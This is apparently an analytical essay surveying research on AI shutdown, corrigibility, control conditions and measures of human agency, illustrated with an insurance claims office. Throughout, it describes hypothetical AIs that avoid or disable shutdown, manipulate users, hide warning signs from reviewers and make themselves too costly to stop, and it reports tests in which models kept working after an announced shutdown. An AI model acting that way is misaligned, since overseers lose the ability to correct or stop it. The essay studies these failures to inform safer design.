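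Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human can tell which case she faces and stops only the harmful one, waiting is worth 0.9. For a rational human, the advantage of waiting over the AI's next best choice is

Δ = min{*E*[*U*<sub>*a*</sub> | *U*<sub>*a*</sub> > 0] · Pr(*U*<sub>*a*</sub> > 0), *E*[−*U*<sub>*a*</sub> | *U*<sub>*a*</sub> < 0] · Pr(*U*<sub>*a*</sub> < 0)}.

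The first term is the good the AI would give up by switching itself off, which is 0.9 here. The second is the harm it would do by acting without asking, which is 2 here. Neither can be negative, so the AI never gains by disabling its switch.

This result assumes that the human allows an action exactly when it is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be wrong to offer its passenger an off switch. For a human who makes mistakes, and an AI whose beliefs about *U*<sub>*a*</sub> follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they derive

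Δ = *σ*² *E*[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

*π*′ is the rate at which the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value to her, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrides the AI's best guess. The AI does better to wait for her decision if it is unsure and her decisions depend closely on what is good for her. If it is confident and her overrides look random, it does better to act without asking. An AI built this way would therefore defer less to a reviewer as its estimate of her judgement fell, even if that estimate was wrong.

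Designers can't fix this just by making the AI more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Also, the AI in their game can learn what the human wants only from her decision. They acknowledge that an AI with another source of information might disable the off switch, consult that source and decide alone.

Later versions of the game weaken the result further. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the AI know things the human doesn't, and finds that the AI sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. In the claims office, for instance, the AI might have read an invoice that the reviewer hasn't seen, and expect her to block a payment she would approve if she had seen it. Letting the two exchange limited messages can make the AI defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*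 (2025) finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The off-switch game explains why an AI might defer, but people also need to know when its deference protects them. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, answer this with a causal model that covers the human as well as the AI. Their example is a future chatbot whose developers trained it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. A user may or may not value the conversation, and the chatbot can't observe this directly. The model follows a chain of events:

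*D*<sub>1</sub> → *H* → *D*<sub>2</sub> → *S* → *U*.

At *D*<sub>1</sub> the chatbot decides how to conduct the conversation, including whether to manipulate the user. *H* is the user's request, with *H* = 0 meaning "stop". At *D*<sub>2</sub> the chatbot decides whether to comply or, for example, open a new window and keep talking. *S* is whether it has actually shut down, with *S* = 0 meaning it has, and *U* is the value of the outcome to the user. *D*<sub>2</sub> and *S* are separate because an AI may be willing to stop but unable to, if it has already started other programs that ignore the request. A person may also switch off an AI that has decided to continue.

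Carey and Everitt then define three conditions.

| Condition | Formal definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | *P*(*S* = 0 \| do(*H* = 0)) = 1 | The AI always shuts down when the human asks |
| Vigilance | If *E*[*U* \| *o*] < *E*[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub> \| *o*], then *H* = 0 | The human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she observes (*o*), continuing is expected to be worse than stopping |
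| Caution | *E*[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub>] ≥ 0 | People can always stop the AI without expected harm |

The "do" in the definition of obedience means that someone sets the request to "stop" regardless of the circumstances, so the AI must shut down even in situations where this particular human would never have asked it to. *U*<sub>*S*=0</sub> is the value of the outcome if the AI shuts down, where zero is neutral. A vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary.

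If all three conditions hold, the system does no harm on average. Everything the human might observe falls into two groups. In the first, continuing is expected to be worse than stopping. Vigilance means that she asks the AI to stop, and obedience means that it does, so she gets the value of shutdown. In the second, continuing is expected to be at least as good as stopping, so she loses nothing by letting the AI carry on. Overall, she does at least as well as if she always shut the AI down, and caution means that shutting it down is worth at least zero.

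This guarantee protects only the person whose values *U* represents. The model has one human, who both makes the request and lives with the outcome. In a claims office, the managers can switch the AI off, but the policyholders suffer when it wrongly refuses claims. If the managers care only about costs, an AI could meet all three conditions for them while ruining the policyholders.

### When a perfectly obedient AI is worse than none

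The numbers from the off-switch game also show what happens when vigilance fails. Each action is again worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The AI always obeys. The human stops a fraction *v* of the harmful actions and none of the good ones, and a stopped action is worth zero. The expected value of each action is then

0.9 − 0.1 × 20 × (1 − *v*) = 0.9 − 2(1 − *v*).

| Share of harmful actions stopped (*v*) | Expected value per action |
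|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −1.1 |

Below *v* = 0.55, people would be better off without the AI, although it has never disobeyed them. At *v* = 0.5, a thousand actions produce 900 units of good and 1,000 units of harm. More training in obedience can't improve this, because the AI already obeys every request it receives. An AI like the one in the off-switch game aims to do what is best for the human, so it would switch itself off if it knew that *v* was below 0.55, whereas a merely obedient AI would continue.

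How much vigilance people need depends on how often the AI causes harm and how bad the harm is. If each harmful action does 100 units of harm instead of 20, the human must stop 91% of them for the system to break even. If each still does 20 units but only 1% of actions are harmful, the system does more good than harm even if the human stops none. False alarms raise the share of harmful actions a reviewer must catch, from 55% to 64% if the reviewer also blocks a fifth of the good actions.

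Under the formal definition of vigilance, whether a reviewer with a low *v* counts as vigilant depends on why she lets harmful actions through. If they look exactly like good ones, she is vigilant as long as *v* is at least 0.55, because approving an action that looks fine then does no net harm on average. Below 0.55, a vigilant reviewer would have to stop everything. If she recognises a harmful action but approves it to meet a target, she isn't vigilant at any *v* below 1, even though the system still does more good than harm at 0.8. Better information could help in the first case, but in the second the office may have to change the target.

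A reviewer may recognise every harmful action and still be too late to stop it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a proposal for AI goals that accept updates, warns that an AI may do significant damage before anyone can request a correction, or may prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect. In the example, *v* should therefore count only the actions that people stop in time.

### What happens when people change their minds

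To be in control, people must also be able to change their goals, so they need an AI that still serves them after their values change. The alignment researcher Alexander Turner proposed non-obstruction as a test of this in 2020. An AI is non-obstructive if, for any of a specified set of changes in people's values and the resulting changes in their behaviour, they would do at least as well with the AI on as they would by shutting it down. For example, a user who stops enjoying a chatbot should be no worse off than if it were switched off.

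Carey and Everitt prove in their Theorem 14 that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, provided that the changes preserve vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if a human who was vigilant in a given situation before the change would still be vigilant in it afterwards.

Obedience and vigilance are enough. After the change, the human asks for shutdown whenever her new values make continuing look worse than stopping. The AI complies because it obeys every request, whatever the reason. By the same reasoning as before, she therefore does at least as well as she would by shutting it down.

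Carey and Everitt require perfect obedience from the AI and perfect vigilance from the human, because any exception leaves some change in the human's values that the AI could obstruct. Suppose the AI would ignore a request in one situation. We can imagine a person who makes that request and for whom being ignored would be extremely harmful. If the harm is great enough, she would do better by shutting the AI down, so the AI obstructs her. The same argument works if the human would fail to ask for a shutdown she needs, because we can imagine values that make that lapse ruinous.

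Non-obstruction ensures only that people do no worse than they would with the AI off, and they may want much more than that. An insurer that changes its mind about refusals can stop the AI and be no worse off than if it had never turned the AI on, but it still needs some way to set the new goal. The theorem also doesn't apply if people become less watchful as their values change. Someone who grows fond of a chatbot may stop checking what it does to her, whether or not it caused the fondness.

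### An AI that ignores instructions but stops when it should

An AI might also work out when people would want it to stop, and stop without being told. Carey and Everitt call an AI shutdown-aligned if it shuts down whenever the human's information makes stopping look better than continuing, whatever she says. If such an AI is also cautious, it is beneficial on average, by the same argument as before.

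Their example is a chatbot that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she asks. This can work perfectly if the chatbot knows exactly how its manipulation distorts her requests, because it can then infer what she really wants and shut down when she would want it to. A more attractive version might be an insurer's AI that stops issuing refusals at three in the morning because it has found an error its managers would care about. Its advantage over an AI that needs constant supervision is that nobody has to be awake.

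Such an AI can still obstruct people whose values change. Suppose the user comes to care only about having her instructions followed. In Carey and Everitt's example, the manipulating chatbot is now worth −1 to her, while shutting it down is worth 0. She cannot correct it, because it treats her request as evidence about her values and never as an instruction. An obedient AI is more useful to people whose values it has misread, if they notice the mistake.

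The two approaches converge if the AI is uncertain enough. Carey and Everitt show that a cautious, shutdown-aligned AI must follow the human's instructions and leave her able to give accurate ones. This holds when the AI does not shut down every time, its decisions reliably determine whether it shuts down, and it can never rule out that she needs it to shut down when she asks it to or when her vigilance has lapsed. The case for an AI that acts on people's values without instructions is therefore strongest when the AI knows those values well, which people may find hard to check.

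### How an AI could become too costly to stop

Even an obedient AI with a vigilant manager can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the claims AI has reorganised the office's records so that nobody else can read them. Keeping it running is worth −5 to the office, and switching it off would be worth −30. The manager won't ask for shutdown, because that would be worse for the office, although the AI would obey her if she asked. The AI is also non-obstructive, because the office does better than it would by shutting the AI down.

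Caution closes this loophole by requiring that shutdown cause no expected harm. This AI fails because shutting it down is worth −30. To pass, it would have to keep the records readable and leave the office able to handle claims without it. Carey and Everitt treat caution as a property of the AI's behaviour, but an insurer can undermine caution just as easily by dismissing its claims handlers, even if the AI does nothing to encourage this.

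People must also decide what shutting down means. Soares and colleagues ask whether an AI constructing a building should halt its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or spend days taking down what it has built. Carey and Everitt suggest that an AI should ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly. For an AI running an electricity network, that could require a long handover.

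An AI that meets all three conditions can still manipulate people's moods, preferences and instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to be worth keeping in operation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It could even manipulate people into being vigilant.

They argue that the conditions at least prevent an AI from avoiding shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. This seems too strong for withheld information. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example would catch every harmful action, but the AI hides enough of the warning signs to reduce *v* to 0.6. The average value falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The AI still obeys her, and she still loses nothing by stopping it. She remains vigilant by the formal definition, because approving an action that looks fine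 is still worthwhile on average. Yet the AI has avoided 40% of the shutdowns she would have wanted. The three conditions prevent the AI from making her worse off than she would be without it, but they don't require it to give her the information she would need to do better.

### Four ways to build an AI that accepts shutdown

Carey and Everitt compare three earlier methods with one of their own.

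| Method | What it secures | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | No reason to pay any cost to change the chance of a shutdown request | The human stays vigilant and the AI remains able to stop | The AI may create other programs that can't be stopped |
| Causal indifference | No reason to influence the request, and preparation for obeying it | The human stays vigilant | No reason to keep the human properly informed |
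| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | A reason to learn and serve the human's values | An accurate model of how her behaviour reflects her values | Harmful behaviour if the model is wrong |
| Constrained optimisation | Obedience, vigilance and caution, by construction | The AI can assess vigilance and caution correctly | Both depend on the human's true values |

Utility indifference gives the AI a compensating reward when people press the shutdown button. This equals the reward the AI would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, minus the reward it expects from shutting down. The AI therefore expects the same total either way and has no reason to give up even a little reward to change the chance that people stop it.

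Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this method. First, the AI won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to stay easy to stop. For example, if it writes software to run the machinery on a building site, it won't go to any trouble to make the machines respond to a shutdown command. Second, it plans as though nobody will press the shutdown button, which can lead to strange behaviour. Suppose the AI gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the AI builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The AI ignores the case where the button is pressed, so it values this option at 10 and builds the device.

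Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, avoids the problem of uncontrollable programs. The AI chooses a plan that works well both when the request is set to "continue" and when it is set to "stop". It ignores any effect its actions might have on which request it gets. Because the plan has to work well in the second case, the AI keeps itself and its programs ready to stop.

Neither kind of indifference guarantees that the operator stays vigilant. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the AI manipulates an operator to raise its ordinary reward, not to avoid shutdown. As a result, she sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown she wants. The AI obeys every request she makes, but the average outcome is −1/4, compared with 0 for shutting it down.

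In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the approach behind the off-switch game, the AI tries to learn the human's values from her behaviour and act on them, so it needs no special reward at shutdown. However, it may give its own interpretation of her behaviour more weight than her instructions. Carey and Everitt describe an operator who wants one of three options and an AI that can manipulate her report. The AI believes that manipulation makes her name the next option along, so it manipulates her and corrects for the shift. If it is wrong about this effect, it delivers the wrong option and the average outcome is −2/3. Leaving her alone and doing as she asks would give +2/3 whether or not the AI understood manipulation.

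Carey and Everitt's own proposal is constrained optimisation, in which the AI pursues its task but considers only plans that are obedient and cautious and that keep the human vigilant. The method is certain to choose such a plan if one exists. But checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what is good for the human, and designers who knew that could tell the AI to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. Whether such approximations come close enough to perfect vigilance remains an open question.

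### Whether obedience is hard to secure, and what it costs

Some philosophers doubt that obedience is as hard to secure as this literature suggests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the claim that it would be hard to build a competent AI that lets people shut it down before it causes an existential catastrophe. One argument for this claim is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an AI that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button is not pressed will try to prevent people from pressing it.

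Thorstad replies that in this model nobody has yet asked the AI to stop. He compares the AI to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, partly because an urgent request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous. In tests he reviews, some leading models kept working after an announced shutdown, but clearer instructions greatly reduced this.

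Thorstad's argument is a fair challenge to anyone who treats resistance as inevitable. But it relies on the same reasoning as the off-switch game, so it works only if the AI cares about what people want and believes that the person making the request has good reason to. Thorstad says that people who expect resistance need to defend the assumption that an AI would lack this concern, but people who plan to rely on an AI's obedience equally need to show that the AI would have it. His argument also doesn't help a reviewer who never makes the request.

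Thorstad also warns that some methods for preventing resistance make an AI less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, for example, train AI in a simple grid game to have no preference between longer and shorter games. In an example Thorstad works through, a game lasts two steps unless the AI presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary AI often learns to press the button and collect more coins. An AI trained with their method chooses short and long games equally often, however many coins the longer game offers. Cullen and colleagues recognise this drawback. It may be acceptable if the AI would otherwise resist shutdown, but people who overestimate that danger will give up usefulness for protection they don't need.

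### Building obedience into the AI's priorities

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward can make an AI corrigible in every environment of a certain kind, including ones where the AI can tamper with its own reward. He replaces the single reward with five, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. He caps the task reward and gives each of the others enough weight that no gain on the task can outweigh violating it. In a single round of the off-switch game, an AI that maximises the weighted total always waits for the human. If the AI learns the rewards imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to the error.

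Nayebi's design would secure obedience, but he also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so a corrigible AI can do harm on average and an AI that people can't correct can do good. His proof that the design is beneficial builds on Carey and Everitt's and has to assume vigilance and caution.

His extension to many rounds adds a meter for gradual loss of control, which rises with risky actions. He shows that control is unlikely to slip far as long as the AI commits no violations. His guarantee of benefit over many rounds is much weaker, because it allows errors only if the worst expected value of the task in any round is at least *B*, the upper limit on what a single round can be worth. As stated, this requires every round to reach that limit, and the permitted error is then zero, so his result for a single round is more useful.

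Nayebi also shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI, such as one that attackers have altered, will ever stop being corrigible. Inspectors can efficiently check a limited number of steps, so a company could test its claims AI over a fixed period but could not certify that it will always remain corrigible.

The design would also be demanding for the people who use it. Because waiting for approval has the highest priority, the AI asks about every action it can ask about. An insurer with ten thousand storm claims would need at least ten thousand approvals, and the guarantee of benefit assumes that the reviewer stays equally vigilant throughout.

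## Whether a person in the system still acts as an agent

An approval record doesn't show whether a reviewer judged each claim or just approved whatever the AI recommended. To tell the two apart, someone has to ask what she would do if her approvals had different consequences.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal test for agents, based on whether a system would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

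In 2018, Orseau and colleagues defined an agent as a system whose behaviour is easy to describe as pursuing some objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what the system actually does, so it may wrongly include a rock. An office that judges its reviewers by their approval records could likewise count a reviewer as an agent when they aren't acting as one.

### How the test works

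Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (*D*). Because of ice on the floor, it reaches the square it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. Its final position is *X*. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility, *U*, is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

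Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, while going left finds it with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. Suppose someone changes *q* to 0.1 and the mouse learns this over many trials. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. It would also switch if *q* stayed at 0.9 and the ice became so slippery that *p* fell to 0.25.

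The model's object-level variables, *D*, *X* and *U*, describe what happens on one occasion. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes how it depends on the others. The mechanism variables are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness *p* and the cheese's usual location *q*. Lifting the mouse into the left square during one trial changes *X* but gives the mouse no chance to adapt. Changing *p* in every trial alters a mechanism, and the mouse can learn from that.

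The procedure for finding agents has three steps.

1. **Find the causal links.** The experimenter fixes every variable except two, changes one of them (*W*) and observes whether the other (*V*) responds. If *Y* stands for all the fixed variables, *W* influences *V* when *P*(*V* | do(*Y* = *y*, *W* = *w*)) ≠ *P*(*V* | do(*Y* = *y*, *W* = *w*′)) for some choice of values. This finds the obvious links from *D* to *X* and from *X* to *U*. It also finds links from *p* and *q* to the mouse's rule.
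2. **Find out why a rule responds.** The experimenter makes two checks on each link from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V*. The link must remain when nothing further along responds to *W*, which shows that *W* matters for its own sake. It must also disappear when nothing responds to *V*, which shows that *V* was adapting in order to have an effect.
3. **Label the variables.** If a link passes both checks, *V* is a decision and *W* is an objective. Decisions and objectives joined by such links belong to the same agent.

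The link from *q* to the mouse's rule passes both checks. Nothing in the model depends on *U*, so *U* has no effects to cut off, and the mouse would have no reason to adapt if its choice stopped affecting its position. The link from *p* fails the first check, because the mouse would stop caring about the ice if its position didn't affect whether it found the cheese. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its objective, and position is only a means to the cheese.

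Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the correct labels under five assumptions. One assumption is that agents always choose the best available policy, but a tired reviewer may not do so.

### Testing a claims reviewer

Suppose the AI that handles claims errs in 1% of cases, and a check costs $20 and catches every error. If an error costs $1,000, approving without a check loses $10 on average, so checking isn't worthwhile. If an error costs $100,000, the average loss is $1,000, so checking is worthwhile. Checking becomes worthwhile when an error costs more than $2,000, because the average loss then exceeds $20.

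To test the reviewer, the office could raise the cost of an error from $1,000 to $100,000, tell her, and see whether she starts checking the files. If she does, she is acting as an agent. She may have been one even while she approved every file unread, because that was sensible when errors cost less.

A reviewer who knows the stakes have changed but has no time or authority to change her rule just passes on the AI's recommendations as her own decisions. For example, if a check takes half an hour and she must close sixty files in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, so she can't act on the news that errors have become a hundred times as serious.

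The second step of the procedure can also show what she is trying to achieve. Suppose she checks more files when errors become more harmful to customers. She may care about the customers, or her bonus may depend on complaints. The office could keep her bonus constant and change the harm again. If she still adapts, the customers' welfare is one of her objectives, and if she no longer does, she was protecting her bonus.

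A person can be an agent for one outcome and a relay for another. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar division in actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward from each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. If the effects of an action change but the critic's predictions do not, the actor's choices stay the same. An employee who must stay close to an algorithm's predictions to keep their job, as STAT reported of NaviHealth, is in much the same position.

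A reviewer can pass the test and still be a poor safeguard, because the result doesn't depend on what her objective is. For example, she passes if she adapts skilfully to maximise her bonus. Vigilance, by contrast, concerns whether she stops the AI when stopping is better.

### When the answer depends on how the test is done

Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because people usually adapt when suitably informed and are easy to inform in words. But people working in an office may not be suitably informed. If appeals go to another department, for example, a reviewer may never learn that her errors have become more harmful. The method would classify her as an agent if an experimenter told her, but nobody tells her in her normal work. A useful test would change the consequences of her errors and let her find out only through her usual channels.

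The result also depends on whether the test includes whoever designed the role. Suppose a heater starts to cool the room. A thermostat already on the wall won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a trained AI whose parameters no longer change usually isn't an agent by this definition, but the process that trained it is.

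Kenton and colleagues favour including the creation process when the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour, since simple agents get much of their direction from it. This makes sense for thermostats but can be misleading for a reviewer. If errors become more serious and the managers rewrite her checklist, her behaviour changes and the role passes the test, even though she may have contributed nothing. To find out whether she is an agent herself, the experimenter has to keep the checklist fixed and see whether she departs from it.

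The choice of variables can cause a similar mistake. If a model omits a decision, the procedure labels the effects of that decision as decisions. If the diagram leaves out the managers, the procedure could therefore attribute their choices to the reviewer. The procedure also treats a human and an AI with the same objective as one agent, so it can't separate their roles. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

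An insurer could run a rough version of the procedure by raising the stakes for a random half of the files, telling the reviewers which ones, and comparing how often they check in each half. The full procedure requires holding every variable constant, which no insurer could do in a working office.

### How much of the outcome comes from the person

A different approach asks how much the person contributes to what the system does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as

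Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

*Z* is the action the whole system takes, such as paying or refusing a claim. *Y* stands for everything the automated module observed, concluded and recommended. The entropy *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*z*) measures uncertainty about the action in bits, and is 1 for a fair coin. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the module's variables are known. In the model, this remaining uncertainty can come only from the person. Her responsibility is 0 if the module's variables completely determine the action, and 1 if knowing them does not reduce the uncertainty at all.

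Suppose the claims AI recommends payment half the time and refusal half the time, so that *H*(*Z*) = 1. The reviewer overrides 2% of its recommendations, and nothing in the AI's variables predicts which. Then

Resp(*Z*) = −0.02 log<sub>2</sub> 0.02 − 0.98 log<sub>2</sub> 0.98 ≈ 0.14.

If the person flips a coin to decide whether to override the AI, her responsibility rises to 1. If the AI displays its confidence and she overrides it whenever that confidence is below 70%, her responsibility is 0, because anyone who knows the AI's variables can predict all her decisions.

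The table compares these results with the causal test. The last row assumes that the AI's errors are equally common in both directions and that nothing in its variables predicts them.

| How the reviewer behaves | Responsibility | Would she change her rule if errors became more or less costly? |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides 2% of recommendations on a whim | 0.14 | No |
| Flips a coin for each file | 1 | No |
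| Follows the managers' rule about displayed confidence | 0 | No |
| Follows her own rule about displayed confidence and revises it when the stakes change | 0 | Yes |
| Checks every file and corrects the AI's errors, which occur in 1% of cases | 0.08 | Yes |

The measure captures how much influence a person has, but not whether she uses it for a purpose. Suppose each wrong decision costs $100,000. Over a thousand claims, the reviewer in the last row spends $20,000 on checks and prevents about $1 million in losses. The coin-flipper makes about 500 wrong decisions, which cost $50 million, yet her score is more than twelve times the reviewer's.

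The score also depends on the mix of cases. If the AI recommends payment 90% of the time instead of 50%, the reviewer who overrides 2% of its recommendations on a whim scores 0.27 instead of 0.14, because the system's actions vary less and her whims account for a larger share of the variation. Comparing two offices' scores could therefore be misleading unless they handle similar claims.

### The weapons example

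Douer and Meyer apply their measure to a weapon system that detects objects and classifies them as targets or non-targets. A human operator sees the classification, has some independent information, and decides whether to engage. They measure how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets by sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between typical readings for targets and for non-targets. In the main calculation, 20% of the objects are targets, and the human and the machine use the same values for hits and mistakes.

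| Machine's sensitivity relative to the human's | Human responsibility |
|---|---|
| Less than one third | Almost 1 |
| Equal, both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal, both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than double | Below 0.2 |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

Douer and Meyer assume that the operator in this example is rational, knows how good the machine is, and can override any classification. She would pass the causal test, because she would change her rule if the value of a hit or a mistake changed. Her responsibility is still low when the machine is much better than she is, since it is rational to follow it nearly every time.

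A person relies on the machine less if its designers value the outcomes differently than she does. When the machine is three times as sensitive as she is and its designers share her preferences, her responsibility is below 0.1. If her threshold for engaging is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's, her responsibility rises to between 0.4 and 0.5. Valuing the outcomes differently can therefore keep a person involved even when the machine is more sensitive.

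Douer and Meyer conclude that human responsibility is often low even when people have major functions, and that policies requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. Their model gives the same score whether the operator must approve each engagement or can only abort it, provided time doesn't matter. They also describe a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which someone has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out. Such a person may face legal blame for outcomes she hardly influenced.

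This is a good argument against treating an operator's presence as proof of control, but a weaker one for removing her, because the score averages over all cases. Even the reviewer who corrected every error scored only 0.08. Douer and Meyer say that people have significant responsibility when they contribute something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. A reviewer who sees only an AI-written summary and always responds to the same summary in the same way would score 0, however conscientious she was. Giving her the original photographs and a telephone might raise her score more than telling her to think harder.

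The model assumes that the system's behaviour doesn't change over time, so it doesn't cover reviewers who learn or gradually lose interest. The weapons calculation is also theoretical. It shows how responsible an ideal operator would be, rather than measuring what real operators do.

### What the person could do

ResQu measures the influence a person has in practice. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures the influence she could have. It is the greatest amount of information that her actions can carry to a later state of the world:

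*E* = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is a sequence of actions, *S* is the state that follows, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *S*. The maximum is over every way she could choose her actions.

A reviewer who can reliably pay or refuse a claim has 1 bit of empowerment. If she can also reliably send an inspector or refer the case to a specialist, she can choose among four outcomes and has 2 bits. If the office pays the claim whatever she decides, she has zero bits. If her decision stands half the time and a coin flip decides the rest, the result matches her choice 75% of the time and she has 0.19 bits.

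Someone who always follows a good AI can have a ResQu score of 0 and still have 1 bit of empowerment, because she could refuse. Much recent research instead uses effective empowerment, which measures the information in what she actually does rather than the maximum over what she could do. For the reviewer who overrides 2% of recommendations and whose signature settles the claim, effective empowerment is 0.14 bits once the AI's recommendation is known, the same as *H*(*Z* | *Y*) in ResQu. The original measure ignores any penalty for using an option, so a reviewer who would lose her job for disagreeing still has 1 bit of empowerment.

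In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) add a measure of influence in the other direction, called plasticity, which is the extent to which a system's observations affect its actions. In their example, a mouse moves along a row of rooms, each with a light and a switch. In the first room the switch does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse has much to learn and no control. In the last room the mouse controls the light completely but learns nothing new from it. Abel and colleagues prove a limit on the sum of plasticity and empowerment over the same period, so a system can't maximise both at once.

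They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. This condition is easier to meet than the causal test. A thermostat in changeable weather would seem to meet it, because the thermostat and the temperature affect each other. A reviewer who works as a relay could meet it too. Two-way influence seems necessary for a person to act as an agent in an office, but it doesn't show that she can change her rule for a reason.

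### Building AI to preserve people's power

An AI could in principle aim to increase people's empowerment without knowing what they want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a programming assistant. The method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of a program is, then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation whose estimated probability stays above 2<sup>−*η*</sup>, where *η* is a threshold the designers choose. The assistant therefore writes the predictable part and stops where the programmer is likely to face a real choice.

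In a study with 18 people, Ellis and colleagues compared this assistant with an ordinary model limited to short suggestions. Participants preferred the empowering assistant 78% of the time. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.08%, compared with 6.18%). They also deleted less of what they accepted (9.56 characters per suggestion, compared with 12.91).

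These results support the idea that an assistant can be more useful by doing less. They are weaker evidence that it increased anyone's empowerment, which the study didn't measure directly. Ellis and colleagues use predictability as a substitute, because an action that is easy to predict can carry only a little information about the future. But an action that is hard to predict may also carry little, since a programmer's choice of variable name can be hard to predict and make no difference. Predictable text can also matter a great deal. If an insurer refuses most claims of some kind, the refusal is the obvious continuation of the letter, and an assistant that completes it has made the one decision the reviewer should make. Ellis and colleagues tested the assistant only on competitive programming problems.

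Empowering one person can disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment and compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Training neither rewarded nor penalized the assistant for reducing the bystander's empowerment. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, which suggests that the objective matters as well. In a claims office, an AI that gives managers more options could similarly leave reviewers or customers with fewer.

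Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that the standard measure overlooks people's goals, their mistakes and the balance of power between them. They start with *C*<sub>*g*</sub>, the probability that a person would attain a possible goal *g* given how people really behave, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

*I* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *C*<sub>*g*</sub><sup>2</sup>.

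They suggest an exponent of 2, and any exponent above 1 rewards reliability. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty has log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, so two certain options are worth 1 bit. Four options that each work half the time are worth log<sub>2</sub>(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Chin and colleagues' definition of control also requires people to achieve their goals reliably.

To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use −log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*h*</sub> 2<sup>−*ξI*<sub>*h*</sub></sup>, where *I*<sub>*h*</sub> is the power of person *h* and a higher *ξ* gives more protection to the people with the least power. If *ξ* = 2 and four people have 1 bit each, taking one person's only bit lowers the total, no matter how much the other three gain. An AI with this objective would have a strong reason to avoid the losses that Yang and colleagues found among bystanders.

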